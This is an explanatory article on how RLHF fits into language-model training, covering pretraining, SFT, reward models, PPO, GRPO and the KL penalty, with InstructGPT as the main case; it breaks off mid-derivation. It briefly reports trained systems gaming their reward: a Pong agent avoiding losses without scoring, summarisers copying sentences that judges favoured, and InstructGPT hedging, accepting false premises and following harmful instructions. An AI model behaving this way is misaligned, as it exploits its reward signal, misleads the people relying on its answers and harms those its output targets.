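# How RLHF fits into the training of large language models and other generative AI

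## Pretraining, post-training and where human feedback enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a generative AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) then adjusts the first model so that the second model scores its outputs higher. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Large language models go through RLHF late in training, after they have learned to predict text from trillions of words and, usually, have also been trained on example answers.

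### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, so that real text becomes probable. It does this by minimising a loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

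Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. A position adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct token at every position. To produce new text, software picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

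A low loss means that the model predicts well how a document continues. On a web page, an answer may follow a question, but so may more questions (if the page is an exam) or replies from people with the same problem. A model trained on such pages learns to give each continuation roughly the probability it has in the data. The result is a base model, which completes documents and so answers a question when an answer is the likely continuation.

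Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on RLHF, shows the effect of post-training with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with no assistant training, continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush". Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints more output of this kind, which includes John McCain, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and a stray "search:", and ends with calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained from the Llama 3.1 family, names Bush in one sentence, gives the dates of his two terms in a second, and stops.

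Both outputs contain the right name, so here the later training changed how the model used a fact it already had. One example proves little, and the contrast is probably sharper than it would be with a newer base model. Lambert (2026) notes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that base models are becoming more flexible through mid-training and better data mixtures.

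### The stages in order

Each training stage starts from the parameters produced by the previous one. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which trained versions of the small open model OLMo 2 1B, describes this sequence. Mid-training starts from the last pretraining checkpoint, supervised fine-tuning from the end of mid-training, and preference training from the final fine-tuned model. Two rounds of reinforcement learning follow, each starting from the model before it. The datasets change completely along the way, so earlier data affects later stages only through the parameters.

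Pretraining data is a broad collection of web pages, books, code and documents. According to Lambert, it usually contains 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and each trillion takes up about three to five terabytes.

Mid-training uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but changes the text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) describes it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and typically longer than fine-tuning, that mixes general text with more specialised material such as code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds reasoning and the handling of long documents to its targets. The term is new and has no agreed definition; according to *OctoThinker* (2025), it reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. The output is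 still a base model, but it is closer to what the later stages need. In experiments on models of up to a billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that mixing in code cut the largest model's loss after fine-tuning on Python from 2.17 to 1.89, while mixing in instruction data left its loss on a set of general assistant-style examples practically unchanged. These experiments measured loss in small models, so they don't establish how much instruction data in mid-training affects a large model's behaviour in conversation.

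Post-training covers everything after this point. It normally opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses prompts paired with example responses. The loss is again next-token prediction, now usually counted only over the tokens of the response:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y)} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

with $x$ the prompt and $y$ the example response. The model learns to imitate, token by token, and comes out able to treat a prompt as something to answer. People may write the examples, though in many current datasets another model has written them.

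Preference training uses two or more responses to the same prompt, labeled with which one a judge preferred. The model therefore also learns from responses it should avoid, which SFT does not use. RLHF is one form of preference training. Another is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs directly, without reinforcement learning. Lambert describes the resulting change as largely one of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability.

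Other reinforcement learning stages use rewards that don't come from human feedback. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the data consists of prompts whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a coding task with tests. The model writes its own attempts, and the program's check determines the reward. RLVR mainly improves performance on similar tasks.

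Distillation moves abilities from a teacher model into a student. In the conventional form the student does SFT on text that the teacher wrote. On-policy distillation reverses the roles: the student writes, and the teacher scores each token of the result. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a software system for post-training, gives the signal at each position as

$$\log \pi_{\text{student}}(x_t) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t)$$

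This works as a penalty that is positive where the student gave its chosen token a higher probability than the teacher did, and negative where the teacher gave it a higher probability. *OPRD* (2026) reports that several production systems now use on-policy distillation as a primary stage of post-training. According to Lambert, one common use is to train several specialised teachers and then merge their skills into a single final model.

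The proportions are easiest to see in a single documented run. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and intermediate models for every stage of a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. These are the stages behind Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out its reasoning before it answers:

| Stage | Data in | Training signal | Model out |
|---|---|---|---|
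| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and more | Next-token loss | First base model |
| Mid-training, including long documents | 100 billion selected tokens, then 50 or 100 billion more with long documents | Next-token loss | Olmo 3 Base |
| SFT | About 2.27 million prompts with reasoning and answers, mostly from other models | Next-token loss | Think SFT |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs of responses | DPO: favour the chosen response over the rejected one | Think DPO |
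| Reinforcement learning | About 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat | Automatic checks and scores from a language model acting as judge | Olmo 3 Think |

Training the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. Post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings. Preference data is scarcer than SFT data in Olmo 3 Instruct, the family's other main variant, which answers without written-out reasoning. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 2,152,112 SFT examples and 259,922 preference pairs for it. These ratios may not hold for the largest commercial models, whose developers do not publish full recipes. Olmo's own split of training time changed after the first release, when the team ran the reinforcement learning stage for another 21 days on 224 processors.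 Scores were still rising when the run stopped.

### One prompt, one response, one score

Lambert introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is positive when the room stays near 70°F. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. At first the policy switches the heater at random. Over many attempts, training makes actions that led to more reward more likely, until the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Each action also changes the next state, so the policy has to account for later rewards.

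RLHF for language models simplifies this picture. The prompt is the state, and the whole response is the action. A response normally has no effect on which prompt comes next, since prompts come from a fixed dataset, and a single score arrives once the response is complete. (Textbooks call a problem of this shape a bandit problem, after the slot machine.) The policy is the language model itself, and training tries to raise its average score:

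$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r(x, y) \right]$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $\pi$ the policy and $r(x, y)$ the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. In practice RLHF also subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

The model still writes one token at a time, and the training algorithm may treat every token as a step, but a response with nine good sentences and one false one gets a single score that does not show which sentence was false. This signal is much coarser than the one SFT provides, but the judge needs only to recognise a better response, not to write one or state a formula for what makes it better. Ordinary reinforcement learning would require such a formula, which is easy to program for a thermostat, but nobody has one for a helpful answer. RLHF therefore replaces the formula with a reward model, trained on people's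 choices to predict which response they would prefer.

Conversations and agent tasks loosen the one-step picture, because there a response does affect what the model sees next.

### What the name covers

In the strict sense, RLHF means learning a reward from human judgements and then training a model with reinforcement learning against that reward. Many writers use the name more loosely, for any training on preference data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on methods with a learned reward model and treats human feedback as the only source of truth about the goal, but it also describes optimising a policy directly from human feedback as RLHF without reward learning. Lambert also observes that much of the feedback now comes from AI models rather than humans.

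Olmo 3 Think went through RLHF in the loose sense but not in the strict one, although its training had both a preference stage and a reinforcement learning stage. For the preference stage, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs, taking the preferred response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a much weaker related model with 0.6 billion. No person compared the responses, and the stage used DPO, which has no separate reward model. The rewards in the later reinforcement learning stage came from automatic checks and a language model.

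### From simulated robots to written instructions

RLHF predates its use on language. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011, and date the term RLHF to papers from 2021 and 2022. Most later work cites *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which people compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better behaviour. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while the agent trained against it. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500, results on seven Atari games ranged from better than ordinary reinforcement learning to well short of it. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips,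 a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. In an early sign of later problems, when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to a pretrained model, a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. People picked the best of four continuations, and for changes of style, 5,000 such choices were enough for people to prefer the tuned model's text to the original's 86% of the time. Summarising went less well. After 60,000 choices, the models were "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source. The hired judges liked the results, perhaps because copying gave them a quick way to check accuracy. In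 *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues responded with larger models and much closer supervision of the judges. They also argued against relying on imitation alone, because its loss doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a slightly different synonym. Judges preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated examples. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage, but correcting for length reduced it by only about five percentage points. In 2022 OpenAI extended the method from summarising Reddit posts to following instructions of all kinds, in a model called InstructGPT.

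## The original recipe of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a family of three models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, from the GPT-3 base models of the same sizes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training in three steps, and this description became the standard account of RLHF for language models. Hired labellers supplied the example answers for the first step and the rankings for the second.

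| Step | Starting model | Training prompts | What training optimises | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | GPT-3, in each size | 12,725, with example answers | Probability of the example answer | A model that follows instructions |
| Reward model | A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 | 33,207, each with 4 to 9 ranked responses | Probability of the labellers' choices | A function that scores any response |
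| Reinforcement learning | The fine-tuned model of the same size | 31,144, with no labels | The reward model's score, less a KL penalty | InstructGPT |

### Demonstrations

The project had few instructions to train on at first. GPT-3 was a base model, so OpenAI's customers had learned to send it the beginnings of documents, such as a numbered list of baby names that breaks off after "Theo". Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked the labellers to write prompts. The labellers made some up freely, wrote others as an instruction with several worked examples, and based others on uses that customers had described when they applied for access. OpenAI trained a first InstructGPT on this material with SFT alone and offered it to customers in early 2021. Most of the later prompts were instructions that customers typed into its web interface, the Playground.

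The share of customer prompts rises from step to step. Customers wrote only 1,430 of the SFT prompts, 26,584 of those for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. Generating text made up 46% of the customers' uses, answering open questions 12% and brainstorming 11%. Over 96% of the data was in English. The researchers removed personal details from the training prompts, took at most 200 prompts from each user, and did not train on prompts from customers whose prompts they used for testing.

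SFT started from GPT-3 and used the next-token loss on the example answers. The answers were mostly short, averaging 38 tokens for labellers' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. The figure of 12,725 also overstates the writing involved, because the researchers made several training items from one instruction by showing different subsets of its worked examples.

The model went through the demonstrations 16 times, although it began to overfit after one pass by the usual measure, its loss on demonstrations it had not seen. Further passes still raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, neither of which depends on matching the demonstrations word for word. Ouyang and colleagues therefore chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score, so the SFT model they later used for comparison already reflected some information from the rankings.

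Reinforcement learning, the third step, started from a separate set of SFT models, which the researchers trained with two passes over the demonstrations and some pretraining text mixed in.

### Turning rankings into scores

For the second step, labellers saw four to nine responses to one prompt. Most came from SFT models and some from models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The labellers rated each response from 1 to 7 and then ranked them, with ties allowed.

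A ranking contains many comparisons. If a labeller orders four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, then A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D, which makes six pairs. In general $K$ responses give

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so nine responses give 36. The 33,207 prompts could thus yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped. Ranking nine responses takes a labeller much less work than 36 separate comparisons would.

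The reward model has to turn these choices into numbers. It does so through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the results of paired comparisons. Each response has a score $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

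The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3.0 gives about 95%.

Training makes the labellers' actual choices probable. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

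$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \left[ \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big) \right]$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the reward model's parameters. If the labeller did prefer A in the example, the pair adds $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, to the loss. If the labeller preferred B, it adds 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. Now let C score 0.5 and D score −1.0, with the labeller's order still A, B, C, D. The six pairs then have an average loss of 0.23. B against C contributes most, at 0.47, because their scores are closest, while A against D contributes only 0.05.

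The pairs from one ranking overlap, since each response appears in $K - 1$ of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They got better results by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. The model then scores each response once and reuses the score in every pair, which also saves a lot of computation.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, point out that comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores until the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. After that, a positive score meant that the reward model rated a response above the average demonstration.

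Liu, Shi and Sun also give an example in which two models were asked whether they knew who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The judge preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't show whether the reason was the right name, the caution or the greater length. A reward model has to infer that from many other comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 73% could mean either that most labellers firmly prefer A and a minority firmly prefer B, or that each labeller is somewhat undecided.

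The reward model is a language model whose last layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. According to the appendix of the InstructGPT paper, the final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had been fine-tuned on public question-answering and language datasets, although the main text describes it as starting from the SFT model. The fine-tuned GPT-3 was used mostly for historical reasons, and starting from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model gave similar results.

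Ouyang and colleagues measured how well reward models predict labellers' choices by dividing the labellers into five groups and training on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers in the group left out 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a much better predictor of individual choices may not have been possible.

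### One reinforcement learning update

The third step uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested on simulated robots and Atari games. The training loop draws a batch of prompts, has the current policy respond to them, and uses the reward model's scores to change the policy slightly. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 responses in 500 batches of 512, with about eight responses for each prompt.

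Given the prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", for example, the policy generates a response, and the reward model assigns it a score, such as 1.2.

That number alone does not show whether the response was good by the policy's own standards. On an easy prompt, 1.2 may be a poor result. PPO therefore uses another network, the value model (also called the critic), which predicts the final score from the prompt and whatever part of the response exists so far. The advantage is the difference between the result and the prediction. In its simplest form, and leaving out the KL penalty, it is

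$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where $R$ is the final score, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$, and $V(s_t)$ is the prediction at that point. If the value model predicted 0.7 before the first token, that token has an advantage of 0.5. If four good ideas then raise the prediction to 1.5 and the fifth idea is a bad one, the tokens of the fifth have an advantage of about −0.3, even though the response as a whole did better than expected. The value model can in this way spread a single score unevenly over the response, provided its predictions are good. Most implementations blend this estimate with the changes in the prediction from one token to the next, which makes the advantages less noisy but more dependent on the value model.

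The policy should now make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. How far it should go in one update is a harder matter, because the scores describe responses from the policy as it was, and a large change could carry it to outputs that nothing has scored. PPO tracks the change in each token's probability as a ratio,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

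with $a_t$ the token that the policy chose, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right]$$

The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. InstructGPT's training used $\epsilon = 0.2$. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.20 and has an advantage of 0.5. Raising the probability to 0.24 brings the ratio to 1.2 and the objective to 0.6. Raising it to 0.30 would bring the ratio to 1.5, but clipping keeps the objective at 0.6, so there is no incentive to go above 0.24. With an advantage of −0.5, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.16.

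Clipping removes the incentive for a large change in a token's probability but does not prevent one. All tokens share the same parameters, so an update for one response can raise the probability of a bad token in another. The minimum in the formula allows training to correct such changes. If the bad token has an advantage of −0.5 and its ratio has risen to 1.5, the unclipped term is −0.75 and the clipped term is −0.6. The minimum is the unclipped term, so training still pushes the token's probability back down.

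After the policy is updated, the value model is also trained on the batch to reduce the squared error of its predictions. The updated policy generates the next batch.

Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with its alternatives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best variant with a penalty instead averaged 0.74. With no limit, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning needs some limit on its steps, but the policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so it is weak evidence about which limit suits a language model. Clipping also played a smaller role in InstructGPT. Schulman and colleagues went over each batch several times, while Ouyang and colleagues split it into eight parts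 and used each part once. On the first part the old and new policies are identical and every ratio is 1, so clipping can only take effect on the later parts.

Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both limit how much the policy changes. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, a few steps earlier, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts from a fixed reference model over the whole of training.

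### Four models in memory, and how GRPO removes one

A PPO run on a language model keeps four networks available:

- the policy, which writes the responses and learns from them;
- the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy's starting point, for the KL penalty;
- the reward model, also frozen;
- the value model, which learns alongside the policy.

For the largest InstructGPT, the policy and the reference model had 175 billion parameters each, and the reward and value models had 6 billion each. The value model started as a copy of the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter pair for policies of every size, so the reward model was more than four times as large as the smallest policy. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted labelers' choices better, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model.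 It would also have made PPO require much more compute.

Later systems often used a value model as large as the policy. It uses more memory than a frozen model of that size, because training it also requires storing gradients and the optimiser's running averages. It is also hard to train. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), this is because usually only the last token receives a reward, while the value model has to make a prediction at every token.

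Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value model. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score takes the place of the prediction. *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the advantage of response $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

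where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Take the four scores from the ranking example, 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Their mean is 0.625 and their standard deviation is 1.25, which gives advantages of 1.1, 0.3, −0.1 and −1.3. The response that scored 0.5 gets a slightly negative advantage, because the policy's own average on this prompt is higher. The rest of the update is the clipped PPO step described above, with the KL penalty usually moved from the reward into the loss.

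GRPO saves memory but needs more samples. A value model needs only one response per prompt, whereas a group average is unreliable unless the group is fairly large, and Lambert notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than other methods. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the example of the five career ideas, the four good ones and the bad one would all become more likely or less likely together, and only comparison across many responses could separate them.

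The formula has two further weaknesses. If every response in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update except through the KL penalty. This happens regularly when responses are scored only as right or wrong and the problem is very easy or very hard. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which applied GRPO to formal mathematical proofs, dealt with this by collecting responses with nonzero advantages until they filled a batch. Exact ties are rare with a learned reward model, but dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies small differences between scores. Scores of 0.020, 0.010, 0.005 and −0.010 produce the same advantages as the scores above, although the four responses are now practically equal and the differences may be noise in the reward model.

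GRPO determines how scores change the policy, not where the scores come from. DeepSeek developed it for mathematics, but according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), reinforcement learning with GRPO also brought a general-purpose model closer to human preferences. Training with either algorithm is therefore RLHF if the reward comes from a model of human judgements.

### What labellers preferred

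To evaluate InstructGPT, labellers compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. In the result that drew the most attention, they preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The larger model presumably contained far more knowledge, but it responded to instructions by continuing the text.

This comparison does not isolate RLHF, since InstructGPT had also gone through SFT. Comparisons at equal size are more informative. Ouyang and colleagues set every model against the same opponent, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, and found a consistent order at all three sizes. GPT-3 on its own did worst. GPT-3 with a prompt that contained examples of instructions being followed did better, SFT did better again, and the models trained with reinforcement learning did best. For the largest InstructGPT, the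 study reports these direct results:

| Opponent, also with 175 billion parameters | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) |
| GPT-3 with a prompt of examples | 71% (± 4) |
| SFT model | 73% (± 2) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% (± 4) |

The second and third rows are too close, given their margins of error, to show whether prompted GPT-3 or SFT ranks higher. The ranking comes from comparing each with the common opponent.

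FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks, such as classification and reading comprehension, rewritten as instructions. The researchers trained models on about a million examples from each, roughly 80 times the number of demonstrations used to train the SFT model, but these models still performed slightly worse than the SFT model. The researchers suggest that the tasks didn't match what customers asked for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

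The RLHF model's win over the SFT model is the study's closest measure of what RLHF adds, but it has two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may be a better way to learn than imitation, or the RLHF model may have won because it learned from more human feedback. Its reward model was trained on rankings for 33,207 prompts, most of which affected the SFT model only through the choice of its final checkpoint. Ouyang and colleagues did not test what the same labour would have achieved if it had gone into more demonstrations.

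The researchers checked several ways in which the comparison might have been unfair to GPT-3. The test prompts came from people who were using an early InstructGPT and wrote prompts to suit it, so the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results hardly changed. To help GPT-3 do well, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to prompt it with, and they used the text that led to the highest scores from the reward model. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

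Labellers found that InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied. InstructGPT could still accept a false premise or hedge on a simple question. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest version offered several theories. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that the hedging came from their own instructions, which told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Labellers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model would then have learned to score such answers highly, which trained InstructGPT to hedge.

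### Who the labellers were

About 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, wrote the demonstrations, ranked the outputs and carried out the main evaluations. Candidates first took a screening test. The researchers looked at how well they recognised sensitive content, whether their rankings matched the researchers' own, how they answered delicate prompts, and which cultural groups they felt able to judge for. They aimed for about 75% agreement on the first two.

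Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a university degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The contractors worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so their choices partly reflect OpenAI's views. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the model as aligned to a specific group's preferences. They do not claim that these contractors, OpenAI's researchers or its customers are the right people to ask.

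The labellers had not written the customers' prompts and could only guess what the customers wanted, so the study measures labellers' preferences, not users' satisfaction. Because of cost, usually only one labeller judged each comparison, which makes it hard to find the prompts on which people disagree. Labellers also put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The models followed harmful instructions in most cases, and when told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 of the same size.

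OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT had become the default on the company's API, the service through which developers use its models. According to a footnote, the deployed versions learned from the same human feedback as the models in the study, but with a slightly different training method.

### What remains in 2026

Much of the original recipe is still in use. SFT still comes before reinforcement learning, reward models trained on preferences typically still use the Bradley-Terry formula, and most algorithms descend from PPO. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds that PPO and GRPO dominate current pipelines. Even proposals to abandon clipping, such as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), start from PPO's clipped objective.

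The data has changed more. InstructGPT's SFT set had about 13,000 examples, largely written by people. Tülu 3, the openly documented recipe from 2024, uses about a million, most of them generated by other models, followed by about a million preference pairs and a short RLVR stage. The reward has also changed, since in InstructGPT it came entirely from a model of human preferences. DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model that Lambert describes, relies on verifiable rewards for most of its reinforcement learning, then uses preference reward models in a final stage that refines it for general use.

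Of the four networks in the original set-up, the value model has fallen furthest out of use. Yang and colleagues find that methods without one dominate current practice. They add that some researchers see a use for it in long tasks, where an agent may take many steps before it receives any reward and a single score for the whole attempt shows little about which steps helped.

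## How RLHF depends on the pretrained model and stays close to it

Reinforcement learning traditionally starts from a policy that acts at random. A language model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write any particular 20-token sentence about once in $10^{94}$ attempts. Even if trillions of sentences were acceptable answers, the judges would never see one, and training would have no good responses to reinforce. RLHF needs a policy that already writes some good responses, so that training can make them more frequent. Lambert lists this strong starting point as one of the main differences from classic reinforcement learning, and adds that it creates a new need to keep the policy from drifting too far from where it started.

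The reward model depends on pretraining too. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the pretrained network as a source of features. The network turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers (12,288 in the largest GPT-3), and the new output layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If training adjusted only these weights, fitting the Bradley-Terry model would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features, but in practice training adjusts the whole network. Either way, because the model has already learned what a summary or an apology is, it only has to learn from the labellers' rankings which properties of a text people prefer. This helps explain why tens of thousands of ranked prompts can be enough.

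Pretraining also helps shape the reference model, which the policy has to stay close to. This is normally the SFT model, so its probabilities reflect what it learned about plausible text in both pretraining and SFT.

### What the penalty does to the policy

The full objective of RLHF is the average reward minus a charge for distance:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ r(x, y) \big] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D} \Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

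The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the log ratio between the two models' probabilities over responses that the policy writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. InstructGPT's training applied it to each token, with $\beta = 0.02$. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gives it 0.10, the penalty for that token is $0.02 \times \log 3$, or 0.022. If the reference model gives the token the higher probability, the penalty is negative and slightly raises the reward.

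This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that does the rescaling. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$ the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. These add up to 1.75, and dividing by 1.75 gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. With $\beta = 0.5$ the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and C becomes the most likely response.

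| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| Optimum, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Reward gets more expensive along the way. The first 0.46 points cost 0.25 of KL, while the last 0.62 cost 1.89.

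*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that this policy is the best one. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective for a single prompt turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

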